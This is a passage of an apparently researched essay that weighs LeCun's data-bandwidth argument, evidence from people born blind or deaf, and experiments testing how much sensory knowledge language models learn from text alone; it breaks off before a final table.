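LeCun's 2024 figures put the child ahead by about fifty to one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared 20 terabytes of text (10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each) with roughly 1,000 terabytes carried by the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. His newer figures for the two are nearly equal, yet he draws the same conclusion. If the amount of data were what mattered, ten times as much text would put a model ahead of the child, but LeCun presumably still wouldn't consider text enough. The ratio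 is therefore not his real reason for thinking that text falls short.

He may also have softened his position. Observer reports that he said at a conference in June 2026 that building better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way". This doesn't necessarily contradict his "never", because companies now train language models on more than text.

### Checking the inputs

Outsiders can't easily check the number of tokens, because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish it. Storing a token's number in the model's vocabulary takes roughly three bytes, but the English text it represents takes closer to four, which would make the total 80 to 120 terabytes. Neither uncertainty changes the comparison much.

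The phrase "just training on text" is a bigger problem, because it no longer describes most leading models. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the vision features of language models as "basically hacks", partly because developers hadn't trained the models on video. He was criticizing the models of the time, and the calculation doesn't cover models that learn from pictures or video as well as text.

LeCun's figure for the optic nerve has decent support. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed moving natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Different types of ganglion cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average, and the retina's roughly 100,000 cells together sent about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so the same rate per cell gives 1.1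 megabytes a second for one eye and 2.2 for both, which is close to LeCun's figure.

This extrapolation assumes that human cells behave like a guinea pig's. It also treats every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so the true total is probably lower. LeCun's 2 megabytes a second equals 8 bits a second for each fibre. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects animal measurements from about 2 to 21 bits a second, depending on the species, the cell type and the stimulus.

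LeCun's older figure of 20 megabytes is closer to the most the nerves could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply a million fibres by 50 electrical pulses a second and 2 bits per pulse, which gives 12.5 megabytes a second for one eye. Ganglion cells fire that fast only in response to particularly strong stimuli.

Other published figures are lower. *Searching for the Majority* repeats an estimate, taken from an encyclopaedia, that the whole body sends the brain 11 million bits a second. *The restless brain* puts the signal leaving the retina at only a million bits a second, and says that just 10,000 of those reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Multiplying each rate by the child's 57.6 million waking seconds gives very different totals:

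| Where the measurement applies | Source of the rate | Rate | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells in both eyes | Zheng and Meister | 400 megabytes a second | 23,000 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves, at most | Zheng and Meister | 25 megabytes a second | 1,440 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs | Koch and colleagues | 2.2 megabytes a second | 126 terabytes |
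| Optic nerves | LeCun's newer figure | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
| Whole body to brain | *Searching for the Majority* | 1.4 megabytes a second | 79 terabytes |
| Signal leaving the retina | *The restless brain* | 125 kilobytes a second | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | *The restless brain* | 1.25 kilobytes a second | 72 gigabytes |

LeCun's number is a reasonable estimate for the optic nerves. But the totals differ by a factor of about 300,000 depending on where along the visual system one measures, and he gives no reason for choosing the optic nerve to compare with text.

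### Redundancy

A byte of video and a byte of text don't give a learner the same amount of new information. Most of what a child sees in one moment was there a moment earlier, and a small child spends much of those 16,000 hours in the same few rooms. Video compression gives a sense of how repetitive video is. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 187 megabytes a second, while a high-quality YouTube stream takes about 1, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Compression software gets most of this saving by storing only what changes between frames and discarding detail that viewers won't miss.

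The retina compresses its signal by a factor of at least ten, according to Zheng and Meister, so LeCun isn't counting raw pixels. Text can be compressed too, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, although computers normally store it in 8. An ideal compressor would shrink the model's 80 to 120 terabytes of text to between 10 and 15 terabytes. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for four years of a child's vision.

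Text is also compressed in a way that file sizes don't measure. Someone who writes "the cup fell off the table and broke" has already picked out the objects and the event and left out the pattern on the carpet. A system learning from video has to discover that the cup is an object and that the carpet doesn't matter.

Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, put a version of this objection to LeCun. LeCun agreed that text is already compressed and may hold more information for its size, but he replied that a system which learns by predicting missing data needs redundancy. He is right, because a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, and a system could learn nothing by trying to predict one part of it from another. A child can learn that cups fall because she sees many cups fall in much the same way.

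The reply also weakens his calculation. If repetition helps, its value depends on which patterns repeat, and a total in bytes doesn't measure that. A child who saw only wallpaper for four years would still receive plenty of data through the optic nerve. LeCun himself thinks a learner should ignore much of what is in a video, so by his account an intelligent system should discard a good part of the 115 terabytes. He said that his colleagues had tried for ten years to train systems to predict video in full and failed, because nobody can predict the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. His proposed architecture instead predicts a summary of the scene and treats details such as the exact movement of leaves as noise.

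### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits a second. A bit is one choice between two equally likely options.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" gives the simple example of a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. She types 10 characters a second, each worth about 1 bit, or about 10 bits a second. Memory contests give similar results. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, and a record holder memorised those 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros works out at 5 bits a second. Some of the paper's other figures are higher, including 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 bits a second is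 a rough order of magnitude and not a fixed limit.

At that rate, a four-year-old's waking hours amount to 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes, which is less than a millionth of LeCun's 115 terabytes. If 72 megabytes were the right measure of what a child learns from, LeCun's comparison would reverse, and a language model's training text would hold over 100,000 times as much information as the child receives, even after ideal compression.

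However, the 10 bits include only the choices that affect the result of a task. Hitting a key harder isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a skilled player turning a Rubik's cube. The choice of which face to turn is counted, but the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch are not, although the brain and body have to process all of them. Jiang adds that these are measurements of what people do with their bodies, and that a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head remains possible.

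Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a similar objection in The New York Times (2024). He said that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found their case convincing for conscious tasks and memories. LeCun's examples of what text leaves out, such as standing up from a chair, involve the unconscious signals that Sauerbrei says are missing.

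The rate may not be constant either. Lam and Zénon (2021) argue in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* that the brain can encode predictable input using almost none of its processing capacity, so estimates of its processing rate should measure how it handles unpredictable input. When they estimated the rate this way, it rose as the task got harder.

Zheng and Meister also claim that very little sensory information reaches long-term storage by any route, which would weaken LeCun's argument if true. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They answer the objection that the brain also learns without awareness by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself. Edges normally appear at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens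 saw only a range of about 40 degrees, and describing that change takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They argue that other general features of natural scenes can also be described in a few bits each, because the same patterns occur everywhere in the visual field.

The kitten calculation measures how much the animal learned, which can be far less than the amount of data it needed to learn it. If a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time, knowing which is 1 bit of knowledge, but it takes tens of thousands of tosses to be reasonably sure. A kitten may likewise need many hours of looking at stripes to learn its 2 bits. The angle of edges is also about the simplest thing to learn from vision, and the result may not apply to learning how cloth folds or how a full cup moves. Zheng and Meister accept that the brain could in principle learn more than this without awareness, but know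 of no convincing account of how.

The 72 megabytes mostly measures what people act on, while LeCun's 115 terabytes measures what arrives through the senses, so the smaller figure doesn't refute him. A fair comparison with a language model would use the amount of sensory data a child needs to learn how the world works, which neither figure estimates. A child also starts with inherited information. Zheng and Meister put a generous upper bound of 0.8 gigabytes on the instructions for building a brain that the human genome could supply.

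### What text leaves out

LeCun has a better argument that doesn't depend on quantity. People know a great deal about how physical things behave that they rarely write down. He grants that a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, down to hailing a taxi and catching the plane. But he says words cannot describe how to stand up from a chair or go down a flight of stairs in enough detail to do it. If some regularities of the physical world aren't in what people write, and nobody could work them out from it, then collecting more writing of the same kind won't supply them, even if the text contained a thousand times as much data as a child's visual experience.

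Some of this knowledge is missing from text because it is too obvious to mention. Few people have ever written, for example, that a wet towel lifted by one corner drips mainly from its lowest point. But a reader who knows about gravity and cloth could work this out, much as a model could work out the order of subway stations in Chalmers's example. Text also includes physics textbooks, accident reports and a vast amount of repair advice. A model that reasons well can therefore infer some facts that the text doesn't state.

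Other knowledge is missing because people can't put it into words, and the clearest case is how they time their muscles. LeCun's argument is strongest here, but most of this knowledge is bodily skill, which many definitions of human-level intelligence leave out. Under those definitions, the argument matters only if lacking this experience also makes a system worse at thinking, for instance at predicting whether a stack of boxes will topple.

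At most, the argument supports the idea that a machine needs some data besides ordinary writing, which is only part of the claim that it needs the breadth of human senses and understanding. LeCun told Fridman that the reality a system learns from could be simulated.

Better estimates of bandwidth won't settle whether LeCun is right. A more useful experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text, and give one of them video and the other an equal amount of extra training on text. Researchers would then test both models with questions in words, so that the text-only model isn't at a disadvantage because it can't see the test. The answers would depend on physical regularities that a search of the training text fails to find. If LeCun is right, the text-only model's errors will level off however much text it gets, while the model with video continues to improve. If the text-only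 model's errors keep falling, the text either contained the regularities or let the model infer them. People who have been blind from birth offer a different kind of test, since they received none of the 115 terabytes, although touch and hearing may have taught them many of the same things.

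## Evidence from people who lack a sense

People blind from birth are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether human-level intelligence requires the full range of human senses. They have human brains and grow up among sighted people, but they have never had useful sight. Many hold university degrees, and nobody seriously doubts that their intelligence is human-level. So human-level intelligence doesn't require sight, at least in humans.

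Researchers have worked out in some detail what blind people know about the visible world, which they can learn about only indirectly, largely from what other people say and write. When blind people know as much about something visible as sighted people do, language and the remaining senses must carry enough information to learn it. Gaps in their knowledge mean that either those sources lack the information or people don't pick it up.

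John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow as an arbitrary fact but would not understand colour more deeply, according to the neuroscientist Marina Bedny (National Eye Institute, 2021).

### Verbs of seeing and shining

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. The survey had 2,041 pairs and took each person six to eight hours. It included verbs for looking, such as "peek" and "stare", verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", and verbs for touch, sound and movement as a comparison. Another 266 sighted people supplied reference ratings online.

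For verbs of looking, the correlation with the reference ratings was 0.81 for the blind group's average ratings and 0.84 for the sighted group's, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the pairs. For verbs of light, the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups distinguished verbs for quick looks from verbs for long ones, and arranged the verbs of light by how bright the light is and whether it is steady.

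Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the participants had only learned which words occur together in other people's speech, without grasping what the words mean. Similarity ratings of this kind predict how people do on other tasks, blind people also give sensible definitions of such verbs, and the same brain regions are active in blind and sighted people who reason about sentences containing them. They also describe a 1985 study of Kelli, a blind four-year-old. Kelli held out her hands when told to look, but when asked to stop her mother seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She evidently knew that her mother's looking worked differently from her own.

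Which explanation is right matters less for the question about machines, because both imply that the information was in the language. Verbs of light are a fairly easy case, though. A blind person can compare light with sounds and touches, which can also be strong or weak, steady or flickering, but has no such counterpart for colour.

### What animals look like

In a harder test, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults the names of animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to rank and sort the animals by appearance. Another 35 sighted people did the tasks online. The table gives each group's average agreement with the online group, except in the last row, where the researchers decided the correct answers.

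| Task | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 13 animals by size | 81% | 50% |
| Rank 15 animals by height | 62% | 30% |
| Pick the odd one out of three by shape | 74% | 55% |
| Choose skin, scales, feathers or fur | 83% | 69% |

The blind participants did worse on every task, though the two groups' average rankings put the animals in nearly the same order. The blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than cows, but as a group, unlike the sighted participants, they didn't reliably rank bears above cows.

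When blind and sighted participants sorted 30 animals into piles, the two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pink pile of pigs and flamingos and a white one of polar bears, sheep and swans. The blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Roughly a third of the blind participants gave answers indistinguishable from those of sighted people on shape, texture, size and height, but none did on colour.

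Colour was also the easiest property to describe. Sighted participants mostly used the same one or two words to label each colour pile, while their labels for shape were long and varied. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, which works well for shape and badly for colour.

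The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said correctly that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin.

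The argument has a gap, because people may not bother to mention a property even when it is easy to describe. People who can see have little reason to tell one another that pigs are pink. Kim and colleagues considered this and knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than their shapes. If people do talk less about colour, the blind participants may have done badly on it because they had heard too little about it, and the result would be weaker evidence against learning from description.

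### Why things have the colours they have

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding colour. They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people to name the colours of common objects, and the sighted participants agreed with one another far more than the blind participants did. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs picked at random would probably be the same colour and that two cars probably wouldn't.

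The blind participants gave somewhat lower ratings to natural things such as fruit. But the researchers also described invented objects, whose colours nobody could have seen or heard about, and the two groups' ratings of these were statistically indistinguishable. This is the best evidence against Locke, because the blind participants had to apply a general idea of why some kinds of thing keep the same colour.

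Blind participants often gave sound explanations even when they got the colour wrong. Trott recounts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that some thought polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat in the cold. *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports Bedny's hypothesis that blind people pick up this understanding of colour through casual conversation and reading, though she doesn't know at what age.

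*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

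In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues gave a language model the same kind of test. They asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs, such as fruit sweets and painkillers, or an instruction manual and a fairy-tale book, which is colourful to hold a child's attention. All three gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit from being colourful.

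A typical sighted participant's answers correlated at 0.72 with the average of a separate sighted group, and a typical blind participant's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with a typical participant's, whether blind or sighted. Some of the difference may be noise, because the average of 40 people's answers is more stable than one model's answers. GPT-4's answers about how much more colourful one object was than another correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's, but not reliably with the sighted group's. Learning colour from words may therefore be distinctive in some way.

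OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so it is hard to confirm that the model learned only from text. The model's own explanations don't help confirm this, since its answer about the manual began "Most I've seen". Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, and cites Emily Bender's essay on why the analogy is bad. Blind people have bodies, other senses and a lifetime of dealing with objects. Their results can show what information language carries without implying that they learn as a model does.

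What blind people know about color is a poor guide to how much text can teach. Hauptman and colleagues note that in earlier work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while GPT-4 gives the color of aardvarks as brown and of axolotls as pink. Many of the blind participants' gaps were therefore in facts that people had written down, and a language model trains on far more writing than any person could read.

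### Losing a sense and losing language

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in 1887, Keller was six and had some home-made signs but no full language. Sullivan finger-spelled words into her hand, and within weeks Keller grasped that things have names. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Fifty years before Sullivan began teaching Keller, a school for the blind in Boston taught Laura Bridgman, who had lost her sight, hearing, sense of smell and most of her taste to an illness at the age of two. Bridgman still learned to read, write and converse by touch.

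These cases challenge the requirement claim more than blindness alone does, because both people had to rely almost entirely on touch and the sense of their own bodies. But they are only two people, both had unusually devoted teaching, and both could see and hear for at least their first year and a half. Deaf-blindness from birth would be a stricter test, but its causes, which include infections during pregnancy and genetic syndromes, often affect the brain as well.

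Keller's progress also depended on learning a language. Comparing deaf children can separate, at least roughly, the effects of lacking a sense from the effects of lacking a language. Children whose deaf parents sign can't hear, but they have a full language from birth. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who often don't sign, and some of these children have little access to any language in their early years.

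Brenda Schick and colleagues compared deaf and hearing children in 2007 using false-belief tasks, in which a child might have to predict where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was out of the room. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Deaf children of hearing parents, whose language was delayed, did worse, even on versions that required little language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found a similar pattern among adults in Nicaragua, where deaf people began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. Older signers, who had learned an early form with few signs for thinking and believing, did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better.

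Understanding of number seems to be affected too. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf Nicaraguan adults who had no conventional language, only gestures they had worked out with their families. These adults held jobs and handled money, but when they had to match a set of more than three objects, they often got the number only approximately right.

In these areas, missing language early in life harms thinking more than deafness does. This doesn't show that language matters more for intelligence in general, since people with very little language can still live and work among others. A child without language also misses most conversation and much schooling, which may explain some of the harm. To the extent that a text-only model can be compared with people, it has the kind of loss they cope with better, because it lacks senses rather than language. But it lacks far more senses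 than any of these people.

### When sight arrives late

In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux asked Locke whether someone born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight alone after gaining vision. *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2011) tested this with five people aged 8 to 17 whose blindness was treatable. Within two days of surgery, each felt a shape and then tried to pick it out by sight. The test used 20 pairs of large, simple shapes on a plain background so that blurred vision would matter less.

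The patients could match one seen shape to another but couldn't reliably match a seen shape to one they had felt. After a few days they could, and Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* puts their later success rate at about 80 per cent. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told reporters that the improvement was too quick to involve much rewiring of the brain and that the children were "not starting from zero".

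The result doesn't quite settle Molyneux's question. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that the patients may not yet have seen the objects well enough to form a proper visual idea of their shapes. They could match two seen objects, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that, in Schwenkler's view, they might have done so using simpler features, such as the number of lines. But if the shapes were made easier, *Investigating what felt shapes look like* notes, patients might work out the answer by reasoning instead of recognising the shape.

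If the failure was real, knowing shapes by touch doesn't automatically let people recognise them by sight, but they learn the connection quickly. Something similar may hold for a machine that gets a camera after learning from text. The patients could already think and talk about shapes before the surgery, so sight gave them another way to recognise objects they knew.

Other consequences last longer. Project Prakash, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has provided surgery for over 500 blind children in India. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that several were unable to get into regular schools afterwards because the schools wouldn't make allowances for their poor visual acuity and unfamiliarity with print. The schools were as much to blame as the children's eyesight, and the exclusions are not evidence that the children reasoned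 poorly.

Later Prakash studies, with tiny samples, looked at whether patients could use sight to understand other people. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* tested five patients on following someone's gaze, four of them both before surgery and a month after it. It reports that a turn of the head helps, perhaps because people with poor vision can still see such a large movement. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* tested five girls on taking another person's point of view. Its conclusion that people don't do this automatically in the task also draws on sighted children and adults, so early blindness can't explain the result.

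### What these people still have

Most of the blind participants were well educated. In the study of verbs, their most common qualification was a master's degree, and Kim, Elli and Bedny recruited theirs at a national convention of blind people. These groups may know more about the visible world than blind people generally do. Each group also had about 20 people, so groups described as "indistinguishable" may still differ modestly in ways that a larger study would detect.

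A person who lacks a sense still has a human brain, which evolved in animals that could see, hear and touch. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* finds specialised brain responses to living things in people blind from birth, even though their judgments about birds and mammals differ from those of sighted people. Some of that organisation may be inherited, and a newly built neural network doesn't inherit it. The brain also adapts to the missing sense. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, areas that normally handle vision respond to language instead, which may be why some of them are better at understanding difficult sentences. A machine built without a camera won't adapt in this way unless its design allows for it.

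Everyone in these studies could feel objects and sense their own movements, so none of them resembled Chalmers's pure thinker. These cases are strong evidence that people can reach human-level intelligence without sight or without hearing, and the cases of Keller and Bridgman suggest that people can do so with very little of either. None of these cases shows whether a mind could develop with no senses at all.

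## Experiments on what models learn from text and what images add

Researchers can control what a language model learns from, which they can't do with a child. They can measure how much a model learns about the structure of sensory experience from text alone, then train a similar model with images as well and see what improves.

### Looking for colour in text

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. If the lists for "red" and "orange" are more alike than the lists for "red" and "green", the model has learned something about how colours look. A probe is a test for this kind of structure inside a model. A common kind compares the distances between these lists with human judgements of similarity.

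Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, probed BERT, an early language model, and two similar text-only models. They measured human perception with CIELAB, a colour space that gives each colour coordinates for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. In an earlier study, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. Abdou and colleagues averaged the coordinates of the samples that people called "violet" to get one point for violet, and did the same for 17 other common colour words. They then converted the distance d between two points into a similarity, exp(−0.001d²). A distance of 10 gives 0.90, 50 gives 0.08, and 100 gives practically zero, since beyond a certain distance two colours look completely different.

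Inside the model, the similarity of two words is the correlation between their lists of numbers. For violet, the other 17 words form 136 pairs, such as purple and grey, and each pair tests which colour is closer to violet. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs on which the model and the colour space agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Guessing would score about 0 and perfect agreement 1.

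BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the colour words appeared in sentences, so it agreed with the colour space on about 63 per cent of the comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the colour points, the correlation stopped being significant. BERT had learned something about the layout of colours from text alone, but only roughly. It correctly put violet near purple, lavender and pink, but didn't consistently get the order within such groups right.

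Simpler methods than a language model achieved most of BERT's score of 0.26. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and counting which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. The 0.26 came from BERT's best layer, and the average across its layers was only 0.20.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict each sample's coordinates from the model's numbers. With BERT, the formula explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a formula trained on scrambled colours. This is weaker evidence, though it looks far more impressive, because they represented each sample by blending the lists of numbers for the words people had used to name it. If 40 people called a sample green and 11 called it blue, the blend preserves those proportions, and a formula could use them to predict the colour even if the lists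 were meaningless. Scrambling the colours destroys this clue too, so the comparison can't show whether the formula relied on it. Simple word counts did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points, so BERT's geometry probably contributed little.

### From colour to six senses

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a text-only model could connect words to something outside ordinary language. They described small grid worlds in text, gave GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" meant in them, then tested it on "right". They ran similar tests with colours. The largest version of GPT-3 could apply several words that the examples hadn't covered, while smaller models did poorly. Like the newly sighted patients learning to recognise shapes, a model that has already learned how a set of concepts relate to each other may need only a few examples to connect them to the world.

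In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The prompts described the stimuli in text, with pure red given as #FF0000, and included three human ratings as examples. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes an oboe sound unlike a violin. The lower correlation for consonants partly reflects disagreement among people, since the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46. Like Western listeners, the models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar.

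The three highest correlations were for pitch, loudness and colour, which can be described well with numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model that can do arithmetic can estimate how alike two colours are without knowing much about how they look. Timbre has no such code, and the models did worst on it. Some of the apparent perceptual knowledge may be skill with numbers. Marjieh and colleagues treat the correlations as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, but that interpretation is safest for the text-only models, since OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images.

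Their other experiment is harder to explain by arithmetic. They gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colours and asked it to name each one from a list of 15. In Russian, it divided the blues and purples into lighter and darker categories, as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same as in English. It must have learned from language where Russian speakers draw these boundaries, because a camera could not have recorded them. Its English names matched people's less closely than groups of English speakers in different studies matched each other (0.59 against 0.73 to 0.75, where 1 means identical groupings). "Turquoise", for example, was its main choice for 46 colours but people's for only 15.

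### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of words across the senses. The study uses two existing collections of human word ratings, which share 4,442 words. The first, from 829 people, covers seven features that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing, such as a flower, through each of six senses (including sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body.

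Xu and colleagues gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the human participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images. The models' responses at first included objections that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.5 on most of the seven non-sensory features. For pleasantness, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and for movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported correlations of 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 on actions of the foot and leg.

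People also disagree with one another, so the published study compared each model with individuals. In 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, it found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person would. All six of the sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was, so it didn't arise just because models handle abstract words better.

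Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first would fit LeCun's point about standing up from a chair.

They also tested whether training on images helped. If it did, GPT-4 should have improved most over GPT-3.5 on features related to sight. They measured each of the 18 features' relation to sight by its correlation with people's visual ratings, which was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. This relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models also improved on touch, which suggests that what a model learns from images may spread to related senses.

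This is a correlation across 18 features, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to pictures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the companies disclose little about training. One of the largest improvements was in ratings of how easy things are to imagine, which correlated with people's at 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to the 2023 version. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on concreteness, a closely related feature, so it may have misinterpreted the question about imagining rather than lacked knowledge that pictures would have supplied.

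Other comparisons don't show the same benefit. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by similar amounts for colour (0.15), pitch (0.16) and taste (0.16). They attribute the improvement to better training on text, because pictures should have helped most with colour. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were more human-like than those of the newer GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on sound as well as images.

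### What a low rating score means

A model may encode how strongly people associate a word with a sense and still fail to express that as a number from 0 to 5. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested how easily such scores change. Their model, GPT-4o-mini, accepts pictures, but its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, no better than guessing. They then trained it further (fine-tuning) on human ratings of 2,358 words.

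Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among 1,572 evaluation words and the human pattern from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.577, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses and the test included movement. The model received no new pictures and no body, so it presumably already had much of the relevant information about the words and learned from the ratings how to use it.

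But the ratings came from people with senses, so they could have supplied some knowledge as well as a format for expressing it. The improvement also depended on the form of the training, and was much smaller when Wu and colleagues presented the material as questions and answers. The average match with people on individual words then stayed at 0.16, compared with 0.41 after training on English ratings. Low scores in this kind of study are therefore weak evidence that the information isn't in the text.

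*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that the format matters for abstract concepts too. When 21 models freely listed properties of such concepts, no model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while groups of people correlated with one another above 0.9. The models did better when they rated the concepts directly, and larger models did better still. People and models may list different properties unprompted even where their knowledge is similar. Human-level performance usually depends more on whether a system can use its knowledge when a task requires it than on what it lists unprompted.

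### Adding pictures and testing in words

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PerceptualQA, a test of 1,400 written multiple-choice questions that text-only models can also take. Of these questions, 1,000 are about visible things and 400 are about sound, touch, taste and smell. Examples include which fruit has the roughest skin, and which way the opening of the bottom part faces if the number 3 is cut in half horizontally. The correct answer to the second is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered up.

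Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the best overall score of any model tested, at 69.04 per cent, but seven graduate students averaged 86.00 per cent. The gap was entirely in the visual questions, where the students scored 85.20 per cent and the best model, Qwen-Max, scored 61.05 per cent, although it takes only text. On the other questions Claude scored 91.63 per cent, ahead of the students' 88.00, even though it can't touch, taste or smell anything.

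The results don't establish that the models lacked visual knowledge in particular, because many of the visual questions also require mentally folding, rotating or flipping something, while the others mostly require comparing familiar things. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about a transformed object may simply be harder. The models did better on visual questions about colour than on those about symbols, bodies and geometry. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at the folding and rotating.

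Four pairs of models provide a more direct test of what images add. In each pair, developers started with a text-only model and trained it further to accept images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the text-only model first.

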